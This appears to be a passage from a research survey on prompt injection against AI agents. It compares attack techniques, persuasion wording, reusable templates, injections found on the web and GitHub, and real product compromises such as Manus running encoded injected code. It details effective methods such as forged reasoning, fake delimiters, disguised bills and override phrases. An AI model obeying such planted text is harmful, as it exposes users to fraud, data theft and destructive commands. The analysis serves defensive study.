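| An authority is speaking | The writer claims to be an administrator, a manager or the user | The text looks like a system message or a new user turn |
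| A procedure requires the step | The writer says the user's task can't continue without it | The text looks like an error report or a tool's own rules |
| Others have done it | The writer says that other users took the step | The text lists invented examples of compliance |
| The task has ended | The writer says the request is finished or cancelled | The text imitates the end of a document or of the model's answer |
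| The text is the model's own reasoning | The writer says the agent already decided on this | The text looks like private reasoning or an earlier reply |

PIAtlas, the taxonomy of injection techniques in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), also separates prose from format. It classifies a claim of authority as social engineering if the claim is made in prose, and as structural spoofing if it is made with a fake role marker.

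The difference affects how well an attack transfers. An attacker can write prose without knowing how the target formats its input, and a framework can't strip prose out as it can a forged marker. Imitated formatting probably works best when it resembles the target's real format, although rough copies have worked on several models.

### Six mechanisms, usually in combination

PIAtlas covers more than these five claims. Damianakis and Psounis start from a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They arrive at six classes:

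- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or adding a step to the user's task.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source of the text.
- Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect, through encoding or translation for example.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, for instance by telling the model that it is in a simulation or a game.
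- Output coercion restricts the reply, by forcing its opening words or forbidding a refusal.

The classes contain 34 techniques. To see how attackers combine them, Damianakis and Psounis used an LLM to label 8,663 attack templates, 4,663 from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest. One of the researchers labeled a sample of 300 without seeing the LLM's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

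The median benchmark template combined three techniques from two classes, and only 38% of templates used a single class. Instruction manipulation most often appeared with structural spoofing or social engineering. A success rate for "authority" or "urgency" therefore usually comes from templates that also used other techniques.

These counts measure how often attackers use a technique, which may have little to do with how well it works. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions from LLMail-Inject and one other contest achieved their objective. Damianakis and Psounis also find that LLMail-Inject's participants, who faced live defences, favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks underrepresent, so an agent that resists a standard benchmark may never have faced the wording they prefer.

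### Persuasion principles in TRAP

TRAP, the benchmark that lures web agents into clicking a button or link, offers the most systematic comparison of persuasive wording. Each injection combines one of seven principles from psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence with one of five manipulation methods from jailbreak research. Korgul and colleagues report what share of the 948 successful attacks used each principle and each method. Every principle appeared in 540 runs and every method in 756, so success rates can be calculated from these shares.

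| Wording | What the text does | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principle (540 runs each)** | | | |
| Social proof | Says other users took the step | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | Says the agent has always taken it | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | Offers a favour in return | 134 | 25% |
| Scarcity | Says access will soon expire | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | Cites an administrator's policy | 130 | 24% |
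| Liking | Thanks the agent and offers a shortcut | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | Appeals to a shared goal or team | 99 | 18% |
| **Method (756 runs each)** | | | |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds a tail of odd-looking tokens | 232 | 31% |
| Chain-of-thought injection | Lists steps that include the click | 226 | 30% |
| Many-shot conditioning | Gives examples of similar clicks | 226 | 30% |
| Role-play | Casts the agent as a friendly assistant | 154 | 20% |
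| Override | Tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions | 110 | 15% |

"Ignore your instructions", probably the best-known form of injection, did worst. Adversarial suffixes succeeded in TRAP, although GCG's token strings transfer poorly. TRAP's suffix looks similarly odd, but it is a fixed template that nobody optimised against a particular model's weights.

The table can't show how much persuasion helps, because every injection in TRAP contains a persuasive message and there is no plain request for comparison. TRAP has only one template for each combination of principle and method, so the differences may also come from the particular sentences Korgul and colleagues chose. Several of their messages also claim that the click will give the agent access to the content it needs.

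No pairing of principle and method seems to have worked unusually well. The best ones each accounted for 4–5% of all successes, which is roughly 35–44% of the 108 runs that each pairing had. If social proof and the adversarial suffix simply multiplied the average success rate by their separate effects, their combined rate would be

$$\frac{0.319 \times 0.307}{0.251} \approx 0.39$$

which is within that range.

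The wording also made less difference than whether the injection used a button or a link. In a controlled test on one email task, Korgul and colleagues tried the same 35 injections with each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B both followed 46% of the injections with a button and 6% of those with a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 66% and 9%. By comparison, injections using the most effective persuasion principle succeeded less than twice as often as those using the least effective.

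### The best principle depends on the model

GPT-5 was most vulnerable to social proof and consistency, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to authority, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to reciprocity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was most vulnerable to consistency and reciprocity. An attacker who doesn't know the model would do best on average with social proof or consistency, but neither worked best on every model.

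Some of these rankings depend on small numbers. GPT-5 clicked only 80 times in total, an average of about 11 clicks in 90 runs per principle. Chain-of-thought injection can account for at most 46% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, because each model had only 126 runs with that method and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273 times. Korgul and colleagues' claim that the method was behind almost all of those failures therefore can't be right as stated.

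Korgul and colleagues also publish some of the models' reasoning. While collecting restaurant reviews, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a fake administrator's notice, but on a related task it told the user that a friendlier message was spam. The researchers suggest that safety training prepares models better for social engineering than for official-sounding language. Selected examples are weak evidence for this, and the overall results don't clearly support it. Authority wasn't among the persuasion principles that worked best on Claude, and one of the two most effective pairings combined the friendly "liking" message with an override.

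Results also vary by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed an injection in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another with an identical set-up. A principle's rank on one model should therefore be based on many runs, but Korgul and colleagues ran the full set once.

### The Arena's 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues identified the strategies used in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena afterwards, because participants had not been assigned any. One language model described the strategies in every submission. The researchers grouped more than 150,000 of these descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters and had the same model summarise each cluster. A second model condensed the summaries into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand to settle on 27 strategies. They then labelled every attempt with the strategies it used, four on average.

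The three most successful were:

- Fake chain of thought (4.3% of attempts), which presents the attacker's plan as the model's own reasoning.
- Requests to disable critical thinking (4.1%), which tell the model not to question the instruction.
- Rewards and punishments (4.0%), which promise praise or points, or threaten penalties such as being shut down.

Those rates are not much higher than the contest average of 3.2%, and 24 of the 27 strategies had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Only redefining words to make an action sound harmless (1.9%), switching languages (1.9%) and emotional manipulation (1.6%) did clearly worse, and emotional manipulation had only about 18 successes.

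Wording may still matter despite the narrow range. An attempt with four labels counts towards the success rates of all four, which pushes the rates towards one another. Participants also differed greatly in skill, and about 50 of them accounted for 88% of the activity, so a mediocre strategy could rank highly because good attackers liked it.

Strategies that imitate format succeeded slightly more often than those that use persuasion. Six strategies clearly imitate what a model normally receives or produces (fake reasoning, delimiters, tool calls, conversation turns, tool results and system prompts). Six others use familiar forms of human persuasion (incentives, justifications, social proof, authority, urgency and emotion). Weighted by use, the first group succeeded about 3.8% of the time and the second about 3.4%. Many attempts used both kinds, so the comparison is rough.

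Attacks that imitate formatting also had the highest success rates when Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks across models. Written-out tool calls, fake delimiters and fake conversation turns each succeeded about 30% of the time, and fake chain of thought 27%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that fake reasoning did worse because models format their reasoning differently. This is plausible, but a three-point gap is small, and most of the rerun attacks came from the more vulnerable models.

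Fake reasoning was among the top three strategies against OpenAI, Claude and open-weight models alike. Most of the models had extended reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether fake reasoning works as well on a model that produces its own.

The best attack strategies mostly differed between tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents. Only one, hiding a harmful shell command among harmless ones, was in the top three for more than one kind of agent. An attacker who knows what kind of agent will read the text can therefore choose a better strategy, even without knowing the model.

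### Five templates that worked in many places

A strategy can take many forms, so Dziemian and colleagues also looked for near-identical texts. They turned each successful attack into an embedding vector and linked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Five of the linked groups covered at least three scenarios.

| Template | Scenarios | Models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a fake control panel | 21 of 41 | 9 | 63 |
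| Formal document that replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Visually prominent list of high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Fake settings for the model's ethics and behaviour | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Harmless opening, such as a job application, followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 |

In the largest group, the attacker tells the model that its surroundings are simulated and that the injected text comes from outside the simulation. The same explanation fits any scenario, whether the agent is handling email or editing code.

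One person wrote all the attacks in the largest group, three others each wrote one of the next three groups, and nine participants wrote the last. The first four groups therefore show how far one attacker could reuse a template, not that many attackers found the same weakness independently. It is still worrying that one person with a good template broke nine models.

The groups contain only successful attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The 63 attacks might have come from 100 attempts or from several thousand. The texts were also not completely generic, because participants could see the conversation and the target action and could change a few words to suit each scenario. They could reuse the frame around the attacker's goal but still had to fill in the goal.

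### Commands and paperwork

Hofer and colleagues found that different styles of injection worked on weak and strong models. They read the successful injections that TAP had written and saw two broad styles. Commanding injections try to override the user's task. They are written to look like a message from an administrator, a notice that the previous context has ended, or machine-readable data that the agent must execute. Task-fitting injections, which Hofer and colleagues call "exploitative", make the attacker's action look like part of the work the user requested.

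Commands worked very well on Qwen3-4B. A generic claim of authority often succeeded on TAP's first or second draft, and it didn't matter much whether the agent was booking travel or managing a bank account. GPT-5 generally ignored such commands and carried on with the user's task.

The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked more like ordinary paperwork. In one case, the user had asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the injection was disguised as a bill with the attacker's payment details. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and requested confirmation, but still included the details in its plan. In another case, the user wanted a calendar event, and the injection was disguised as the calendar's own rules, requiring the agent to delete a file before making changes.

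The two styles can overlap. The fake calendar rules, for example, also contained commands and a threat to block the agent's access if it didn't comply. Hofer and colleagues don't report how many successful injections belonged to each style, so the contrast comes from their reading of examples rather than a controlled comparison.

If the contrast holds, an outsider faces a trade-off. They can write commands without knowing the user's task, but commands often fail on strong models. A fake bill is plausible only when the agent is handling bills. This might help explain why TAP's universal wrappers worked on GPT-5 in familiar environments but never in the travel environment, where wording that resembles office or banking paperwork could easily seem out of place.

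The Arena's results fit this account less well. Fake delimiters were among the leading strategies against both the GPT and Claude families, although Hofer and colleagues found that generic attempts to close off the context mostly failed on GPT-5. Attacks claiming that an action was necessary for the user's goal succeeded 3.1% of the time across the Arena's models, about the contest average. This strategy is close to the fake calendar rule.

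Differences between the tests could explain this. Hofer and colleagues ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning, while most Arena models had reasoning switched off. Arena participants could also see the conversation, which probably helped them write a convincing fake continuation. Testing both styles on one model, with and without reasoning and with the same knowledge of the task, would show which difference matters.

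### What an automated researcher found on newer agents

More recent evidence comes from *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AHA, uses AI agents to investigate why attacks work. Before writing an attack, AHA must state the weakness the attack should exploit and the result that would disprove this hypothesis. It keeps an explanation, called a vulnerability concept, only after at least three confirmations, including at least one from a successful attack. The share of confirmations must also be high enough.

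They ran AHA on three benchmarks against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each with MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These 18 combinations produced 117 concepts in eight families. The largest family, with 29 concepts, was claimed authorisation, where the agent accepts a claim of permission without checking it. It appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations.

Claimed authorisation was also the least dependable attack family. About 20% of its conclusive tests contradicted the proposed explanation, compared with 7% for attacks that split a harmful change into harmless-looking steps. A false claim of permission is therefore worth trying on many agents, but it fails whenever the agent looks for independent proof.

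Fictional framing appeared in only two of the 18 combinations, even though the Arena's most widely successful template was a simulation. Newer models may resist fiction better, but the totals count only concepts that survived testing, so they don't show whether AHA often tried fictional framing and failed or seldom tried it. The attacks also differ in kind, since one of the three benchmarks consists entirely of direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user.

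Explanations proved more reusable than finished attacks. With one attempt per new case, attacks that AHA wrote from its stored concepts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search method and about 37% for the benchmarks' own published attacks. AHA therefore led the search method by about 14 points, but led the published attacks, the best available alternative, by only about 10.

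Mao and colleagues also moved concepts between models on the direct-attack benchmark. Concepts from another model had, on average, 88% of the success rate of the target model's own concepts. AHA uses knowledge of the task to write a new text for each case, so this is evidence that a reason for complying can transfer even when the exact words change.

### Is prompt injection a form of social engineering?

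Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Several researchers apply the term to prompt injection, with good reason. Damianakis and Psounis argue that models become susceptible to social pressure by learning from human writing, and that training them to be helpful makes them more cooperative. Korgul and colleagues call the weaknesses they found "psychologically driven". The fake bill that worked on GPT-5 resembles an ordinary invoice scam and might have fooled a busy clerk.

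However, researchers use "social engineering" for very different techniques. Hofer and colleagues apply it to all of TAP's readable injections, including those that rely on fake delimiters. Dziemian and colleagues apply it to telling a model to stop thinking critically, which would count as output coercion under PIAtlas because it restricts how the model may respond. Some of the apparent growth in social engineering could therefore come from researchers using the term more broadly.

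Forged reasoning, the Arena's most successful strategy, has no close human equivalent, because a fraudster can pressure an employee but can't insert a sentence into the employee's private thoughts. TRAP's consistency message is only slightly closer to human persuasion. The attacker tells the agent that it has always taken this step before. A person would usually remember that this was untrue, but an agent without a record of earlier sessions may be unable to check. Its apparent desire for consistency could simply be acceptance of a false claim.

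The models' explanations in TRAP also suggest that the persuasion principles weren't what made them click. DeepSeek-R1 clicked on a button that came with a social-proof message, but said it needed to click to see the content. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave much the same reason for obeying the fake administrator. Both agents treated the click as a step in their task and didn't mention what other people had done or any wish to please. However, these are two selected examples, and a model's stated reasoning may not reveal what caused its action.

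Appeals to warmth and emotion also did badly. Unity and liking were the two weakest principles in TRAP, and emotional manipulation was the weakest of the Arena's 27 strategies. These results suggest that models respond to social pressure differently from people, although neither study compared the two.

The role confusion experiments, in which writing style outweighed role markers, suggest another explanation. An authoritative paragraph might work because the model misidentifies the speaker, without evaluating the claim of authority. PIAtlas's distinction between social engineering and structural spoofing would then describe a difference in how attackers write, but not in how the model fails. Damianakis and Psounis allow for this, and say they would merge two classes if models turned out to process them in a single decision.

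A controlled test could separate these explanations by putting the same request in messages of equal length and similar style, some with a persuasive reason and some without, then repeating them in a style that doesn't resemble a user or system message. If the reason makes a difference in both styles, that would support the comparison with human persuasion. If the effect disappears when the style changes, the model was probably responding to who seemed to be speaking.

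## Injections planted on the open web for any agent that reads them

Someone who publishes an injection on a web page doesn't choose which agent reads it, and so knows less about the target than almost any attacker in the experiments above. Researchers who searched the web for these injections in 2026 found thousands. Most were pranks or attempts by site owners to control what AI systems do with their pages, and none of the researchers identified an agent that had lost money or data to one.

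### Google's scan of crawled pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. The archive holds mostly static pages, including blogs and forums, and leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

Google first searched for phrases common in known injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether the text seemed out of place on the page. Finally, people checked the results.

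Google sorted the injections into six classes. Four were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search engine optimisation, and attempts to keep AI agents away. The other two, data theft and destruction, were malicious. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Attempts at data theft were few and crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

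Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies from month to month. The figure is therefore weak evidence that attackers are becoming more interested, and it doesn't show whether more of their attacks succeed.

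### Forcepoint's ten injections

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections from live sites that Forcepoint's monitoring had flagged for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". The injections include a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, a donation link in a page's metadata and a command to delete files.

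Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but he documents only the injected texts, not any agent acting on them. Several look like jokes or puzzles. One contains instructions to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Another contains a request for an API key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition.

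Sewani also argues that templates shared across domains suggest organised tooling, though he doesn't say how many domains shared one. A much larger search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), points to ordinary copying. It covered about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts. Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

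Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these injections. The most common, found on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers. Another, found on 1,018 hosts, is an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever. Injections appeared in a non-standard server header called X-LLM on 1,017 hosts, so one shared server configuration probably explains nearly all the copies of the repeated-string template. A third template, which sends users to a different site, appeared 1,262 times on one host.

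In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% appeared in hosted content such as job advertisements, and 2% in comments and other user posts.

### Pranks, promotion, fraud and destruction

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts by purpose. One text can have several purposes, so the rows overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
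|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the model's output with nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a command, often a destructive one | 157 | 24 |
| Steal secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

The nonsense texts may be pranks or a way to spoil data for companies that scrape the site. An agent that obeys them usually produces a useless answer.

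Injections used for search manipulation range from self-promotion to phishing. Some are meant to make AI systems treat the page as the authoritative source on a subject or write only positive reviews. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one on a phishing site that impersonated a betting platform and presented itself as the platform's only trustworthy address.

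In December 2025, Unit 42 also found the clearest attempt at fraud. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden injections, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The scammer hid them in many ways, presumably so that at least one would get past the filters. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker. Its other examples include the same $5,000 PayPal site that Sewani lists, so the two companies' reports overlap.

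Destructive instructions made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections but only about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection, even if every command in it counts as destructive. Unit 42's share depends on what its own monitoring picks up, and it rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", however unlikely the comment is to work. Google thought the file-deletion command it found was unlikely to succeed, and that most people who wrote such texts were experimenting or joking.

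In 2026, criminals caused real harm through an AI agent by talking to it directly, without planting any text for it to read. Privacy Guides' *Meta’s AI Support Agent Used by Hackers to Take Over Instagram Accounts* (2026) explains that hackers asked Meta's support assistant to link a new email address to a victim's account, and it complied. The hackers could see every reply.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether planted texts work by giving 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed ones. It was higher when software had reduced the page to plain text (3.9%) than when the model saw the HTML (1.1%), probably because the HTML shows that the text is hidden. The models had no tools, so these rates measure only how often a text changed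 the answer.

### A later count on GitHub

The most recent count covers GitHub, where many developers share code and AI agents now sort bug reports and review changes. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments posted between August 2025 and September 2026. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives when it reads the raw text.

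Of 2,281 confirmed hidden texts addressed to AI agents, two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents. Only 43, about one in 3.3 million items examined, were written to make another person's or project's agent act against its owner's interests. Of these, 19 were meant to obtain passwords or other secrets, 16 to make the agent do an unrelated task, and 8 to forge its verdict on a submission.

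The number of attacks per month showed no upward trend from June to September 2026. The counts were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and one account posted 11 of the June attacks on a single day. The number of new issues and pull requests grew by 55% over the same months.

In 24 of the 43 cases, attackers wrote the text for a particular kind of agent that the project ran, and in the other 19 they wrote it for any coding agent or assistant that read it.

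Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline with simulated tools, giving each model one try per attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out 8 of them at least partly. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) carried out none, although Sonnet and Opus often returned no answer, which also blocks the legitimate task.

An injection that stays online can still work on a more vulnerable agent that reads it later. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the planted text.

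### What keyword searches catch and what they miss

Phrases that identify an injection also appear in articles that warn about injections. Khodayari and colleagues checked 27,860 keyword matches from Common Crawl and rejected 57% of them. The problem is worse on GitHub, where people often discuss security. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of posts for 3,721 phrases, and 116 of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering were false alarms.

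Manual review can remove those, but a reported total still mixes harmless instructions with dangerous ones. A photographer's request that AI companies not train on her pictures counts the same as an instruction to send money.

Missed injections are harder to correct for, because reviewers can check only the matches. The fake bill that worked on GPT-5 in the AgentDojo tests needs no telltale phrase, and neither does a false statement of fact. One GitHub attack hid an extra requirement in an ordinary feature request for a game bot, asking that the new command secretly award the requester a million points.

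Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% were outright attempts to override the model's task. Their search made that result likely, since many of its phrases were variations on commands to ignore instructions. The 1.6% compliance rate therefore comes mostly from crude wording of a kind that also did badly in TRAP. A skilled attacker's injections would probably succeed more often and be harder to find.

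Searching for concealed text, as Nakibly and Babo did, does not depend on an injection's wording, but it misses anything written in plain view. An LLM also cannot be trusted to sort the results alone. Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 texts that their classifier labelled as attacks and that passed a check for template text. The classifier had given the other 11 attacks a different label. Searching an archive cannot find injections that a page shows only to AI agents.

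### What researchers knew when they broke real products

Researchers have compromised deployed agents with planted text, but they could test the product first. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack by security researchers at Salt Labs on Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account.

Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus flagged it as malicious, but its response showed that it had begun to follow the instruction before a safeguard stopped it. The researchers then tried disguising the instruction with various encodings until an obscure way of writing JavaScript worked. Manus decoded the text, ran the code on its server, and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and the flaw has since been fixed.

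The attackers therefore knew which product would read the email and that it could run code, and they could see its replies. An earlier attack on the same agent, described in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, relied on a Manus tool that could open a connection to the internet without anyone's approval.

Insinuator's *stealing emails via prompt injections* (2025) describes attacks on the email assistant Shortwave. After several failed attempts, the researchers tried a trivial request to include a certain word in a summary. When that worked, they had the assistant list its own functions and built stronger attacks step by step. The final attack needed only one email, which the user didn't have to interact with directly.

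In both cases, an attacker could test the text on their own account before sending it to a stranger, so it wouldn't matter that the victim's inbox gives no feedback. Someone who plants text for unknown agents can't test it this way unless they guess which products will read it.

### A thousand encounters at 0.5%

Even a very low success rate can look alarming when many agents read the same page. Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena succeeded 0.5% of the time. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying a planted text, the chance of at least one success would be

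$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

But when agents run the same model in the same framework, their readings of one text are not independent attempts. A text that fails on the first agent will probably fail on most of the others. A text can also succeed repeatedly. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which one text worked every time on an unguarded email summariser.

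In an extreme case, a text would always work on 0.5% of the kinds of agent and never on the others. The result would then depend on how many kinds of agent read the page.

| 1,000 readings by | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that succeed or fail independently | 99.3% | 5 |
| 20 kinds of agent, 50 readings each | 9.5% | 5 |
| One kind of agent | 0.5% | 5 |

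Every row has the same average, but in the last row it comes from a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 agents obey. That outcome is less likely than the formula suggests, but much worse.

More generally, suppose the chance $p$ that a text works on each reading varies from text to text, with an average of 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 readings is then the average of $1-(1-p)^{1000}$. Because that curve flattens as $p$ rises, its average can't exceed its value at $p = 0.5\%$, so the attacker's chance is at most 99.3%.

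The 0.5% rate comes from contestants who could see the agent's conversation and replies, and whose text the agent was certain to read. Someone who plants an injection on a web page has none of these advantages. If only one visiting agent in ten has the tool the attack needs, only 100 of the 1,000 encounters can succeed, and even the formula that assumes independent encounters gives a 39% chance of at least one success.

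The Opus 4.5 results can also underestimate how often an injection on a public page would succeed. Opus 4.5 was the hardest target in the contest, and the agents that read the page may include much weaker ones, such as the small model that carried out 8 of the 43 GitHub attacks.

Some site owners may already have the data to replace this guesswork. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 honeypot injections on 18 hosts, some of which contain instructions for any AI that reads them to contact an outside address. The owners could match logs from those addresses with records of which agents visited the pages, and so measure how often agents follow an injection that doesn't target a specific agent.

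## What knowledge of the target is worth and what secrecy protects

An attacker who plants text on the open web usually knows little about the agents that will read it. Developers may want to preserve that ignorance by keeping the system prompt, tool names and choice of model secret. How much this helps depends on how useful each detail would be to an attacker. In experiments that compared similar attacks with and without some of these details, the gains from having them ranged from almost nothing to a more than fivefold increase in success.

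### Fitting the text to the user's task

In a small side experiment with TRAP, Korgul and colleagues measured how much knowing the user's task helps an attacker. The benchmark normally uses generic injections, in which the agent might read that it must click a button to reach "the content". For two tasks, one on the calendar site and one on the food delivery site, the researchers replaced such phrases with specific ones, such as a mention of the meeting's details, changing no more than 20% of the text. Six models each faced 35 templates, for a total of 210 runs per version of each task. The table shows how many times each model clicked, calculated from the published percentages.

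| Model (35 runs per cell) | Calendar, generic | Calendar, tailored | Food delivery, generic | Food delivery, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| All six (210 runs) | 7 | 39 | 14 | 35 |

The success rate rose from 3% to 19% on the calendar task and from 7% to 17% on the food delivery task. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. The sample is also effectively smaller than 210 runs, because all the runs in a column share one task. On food delivery, Gemini alone accounts for 11 of the 21 additional successes. GPT-5 clicked only once more across both tasks, so the test provides little evidence about strong models.

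The starting rates are also puzzlingly low. Korgul and colleagues call these the two most vulnerable of TRAP's 18 tasks, but injections succeeded 25% of the time across the whole benchmark, so these two should average at least that. The low rates resemble those for links in the researchers' separate email experiment (6% to 9%), so the tailoring test may have used links where the main benchmark used buttons. The fivefold gain came from injections that rarely worked to begin with, and an injection that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate.

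Keeping the user's request secret would probably not have prevented this kind of tailoring. An attacker who writes in the address field of a calendar event can guess that an agent reading it is looking for the event's details. Korgul and colleagues similarly argue that attackers can anticipate agents' tasks because people give them nearly identical ones.

Knowing the exact request also seems to help an attacker little. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, universal TAP matched the version that was given the request. However, universal TAP's wrappers never worked on GPT-5 in the travel environment, so an attacker may need to know what kind of work the agent does, which is much harder to hide than a single request.

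Other facts, such as the ID of a particular email, are harder to guess. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker, unlike the Arena's participants, would need separate reconnaissance to learn them. A familiar colleague's name, which helped the attacks in Wei and colleagues' workplace tests, is easier to find because many organisations publish staff names.

### Names, and the cost of a wrong guess

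In 2024, AgentDojo's standard attack addressed the model by name and claimed to come from the user, whom it also named. Debenedetti and colleagues tested how using those names affected the attack on GPT-4o.

| How the injection refers to the model and the user | Attack success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
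| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points. If each rate covers all 629 AgentDojo pairs, its margin of error is about ±4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The loss from a wrong name is far too large to be due to chance.

An attacker who isn't sure of a name should therefore leave it out. Suppose the attacker guesses the user's name and is right with probability $q$. Naming the user pays only if

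$$46.1q + 23.2(1-q) > 45.8$$

which requires $q$ to be above 98.7%. On these figures, naming the model alone never pays, even when the guess is correct.

Concealing the model's name thus protected GPT-4o only against attackers who tried to guess it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may react differently to a wrong name. The result also concerns only the name. An attacker who knows which model the victim runs can test drafts on that model, which probably helps much more than addressing it by the right name.

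### Reading the developer's instructions

Knowing the developer's instructions to an agent has a much larger effect, at least for coding agents. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks placed in the description of a malicious tool that the victim has installed. The agent receives this description with every request, and the attacker wants the agent to run a harmful command whatever the user asks for.

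An attacker who can't predict the request can still plan around the parts of the input that never change. These are the system prompt and the descriptions of the built-in tools, which Xie and colleagues call the internal prompt. In their method, a language model writes the malicious description, tests it against a few sample requests, and revises it. Giving the model the internal prompt helps it match the agent's conventions and work out why a draft failed.

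The researchers built simulated versions of five commercial or open-source coding agents from leaked internal prompts and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4. They compared three levels of knowledge of the target. Each individual agent's rate is based on 100 cases, with 10 ordinary user requests for each of 10 harmful commands.

| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public version | Exact internal prompt |
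|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Access to the internal prompt raised the average attack success rate from 20% to 70%. A related version found on the web did just as well, though it was not identical and may have been out of date. It did better than the exact prompt for three of the five agents, probably because of chance differences between searches. A developer who discovers a leak and revises the prompt may therefore gain very little.

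Secrecy also protected some agents much more than others. Keeping the internal prompt secret almost stopped the attack on Trae and Windsurf, but the attack on Cline still succeeded 61% of the time. All five agents ran on the same model, so a developer couldn't have predicted the difference from the model alone.

The attacker in these tests had considerable advantages. Even without the internal prompt, the attacker could apparently see how the agent responded to draft injections. A tool description is also an unusually favourable place for an injection because the agent always reads it, as it does a rule file. The 20% average therefore does not estimate how often an outsider who sends one email would succeed.

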